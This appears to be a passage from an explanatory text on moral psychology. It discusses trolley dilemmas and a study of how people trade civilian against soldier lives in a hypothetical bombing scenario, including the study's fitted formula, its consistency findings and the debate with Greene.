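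These results make it unlikely that the distinction between the switch and the footbridge is peculiar to Western philosophy. They don't show that the distinction matters morally, because people everywhere could share the same bias, as Singer would expect if they inherited it from the same ancestors. The differences in acceptance also fit the problem about thresholds, because people may agree that a constraint exists but disagree about how strong it is.

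The trolley cases also force people to choose between two extremes. If someone refuses to push the stranger, we can't tell whether she gives no weight to saving more lives or gives it some weight, but too little to change her answer.

### Civilians and soldiers

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) designed a dilemma with intermediate options. Country A is certain to win a war against country B, but can end it sooner by bombing civilians. If A bombs no civilians, six million soldiers from the two sides will die. Each civilian death saves 1.5 soldiers, so killing four million civilians would save all six million soldiers.

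The researchers recruited 1,745 American adults online. Each considered 21 versions of the dilemma with different numbers, then the same 21 with a different description of who was willing to take part. In the basic description, the civilians had opposed the war and the army had drafted the soldiers by force. In the others, either the civilians supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

Someone who only wanted to save as many lives as possible would always choose the heaviest bombing, and someone who accepted an absolute ban on killing civilians would always choose no bombing. About a fifth of the participants gave the same extreme answer every time. But 71% chose a compromise at least once, and these people chose one 58% of the time when it was available.

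The researchers found a formula that matched the average answers. If we round one of its numbers slightly, the rightness of an outcome in which *c* million civilians and *s* million soldiers survive is:

v(c, s) = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

Here α is the weight of civilians' lives, which was 0.61 in the basic description and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. The formula gives these results for some of the options in the war between A and B.

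| Civilians spared (millions) | Soldiers saved (millions) | Score if neither group is willing | Score if soldiers volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.56 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.12 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.19 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.11 | 1.84 |
| 0 | 6 | 1.53 | 1.10 |

If neither group is willing, the best of these options is to spare two million civilians. If the soldiers volunteered, the best option is to spare three million.

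An average can mislead, because if half the participants had chosen each extreme, the average would be a compromise that nobody had made. The researchers therefore also checked whether each person's choices were consistent. Suppose you would rather spare two million civilians and save two million soldiers than spare one million and save four million. In another war, the civilian numbers are the same, but the first option saves half a million more soldiers and the second saves a quarter of a million fewer. If you now chose the second option, no fixed set of priorities could explain both choices.

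In the basic description, 71% of participants, and even 59% of those who compromised, made no inconsistent choices of this kind. Simulated people who answered at random typically made 61 such choices. This is some evidence against Smart's suspicion that our moral feelings are chaotic, though it shows only that people are consistent about one kind of dilemma during a single session.

Guzmán and colleagues thought their results refuted Greene's theory, according to which an emotional alarm forbids harming the innocent and can't be balanced against saving lives. Greene replied that his theory doesn't deny that people can compromise. The research team answered in *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues 2023) that this missed their main point, which was that people compromised consistently. They argued that neither emotion nor conscious reasoning could explain that consistency.

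They are probably wrong to rule out conscious reasoning completely. Someone could decide always to spare half the civilians, and this rule would never produce an inconsistency, except through rounding. But participants usually saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more soldiers, so most participants can't just have been following that rule.

The study is good evidence that many people consider both the number of lives and who would die. Other research suggests they consider more than this. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025) reviews work on whether people also think about what they would agree to in a negotiation, or what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

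This helps pluralists answer the charge that philosophers invented their verdicts, but it doesn't show that there are several basic principles. A single formula fits the average answers about the war. An ideal utilitarian could say that it measures how good each outcome is, while Ross could say that it describes how people balance two duties, and both would predict the same answers.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. A person could give nobles' lives twice the weight of peasants' lives in every decision and never contradict himself. In the experiment, the weight of civilians' lives fell from 0.61 to 0.49 when the civilians supported the war. Perhaps people who support a war have a weaker claim to protection from it, but bombs would also kill children too young to have an opinion, and most of us would think it wrong to count their lives for less because of their parents' beliefs.
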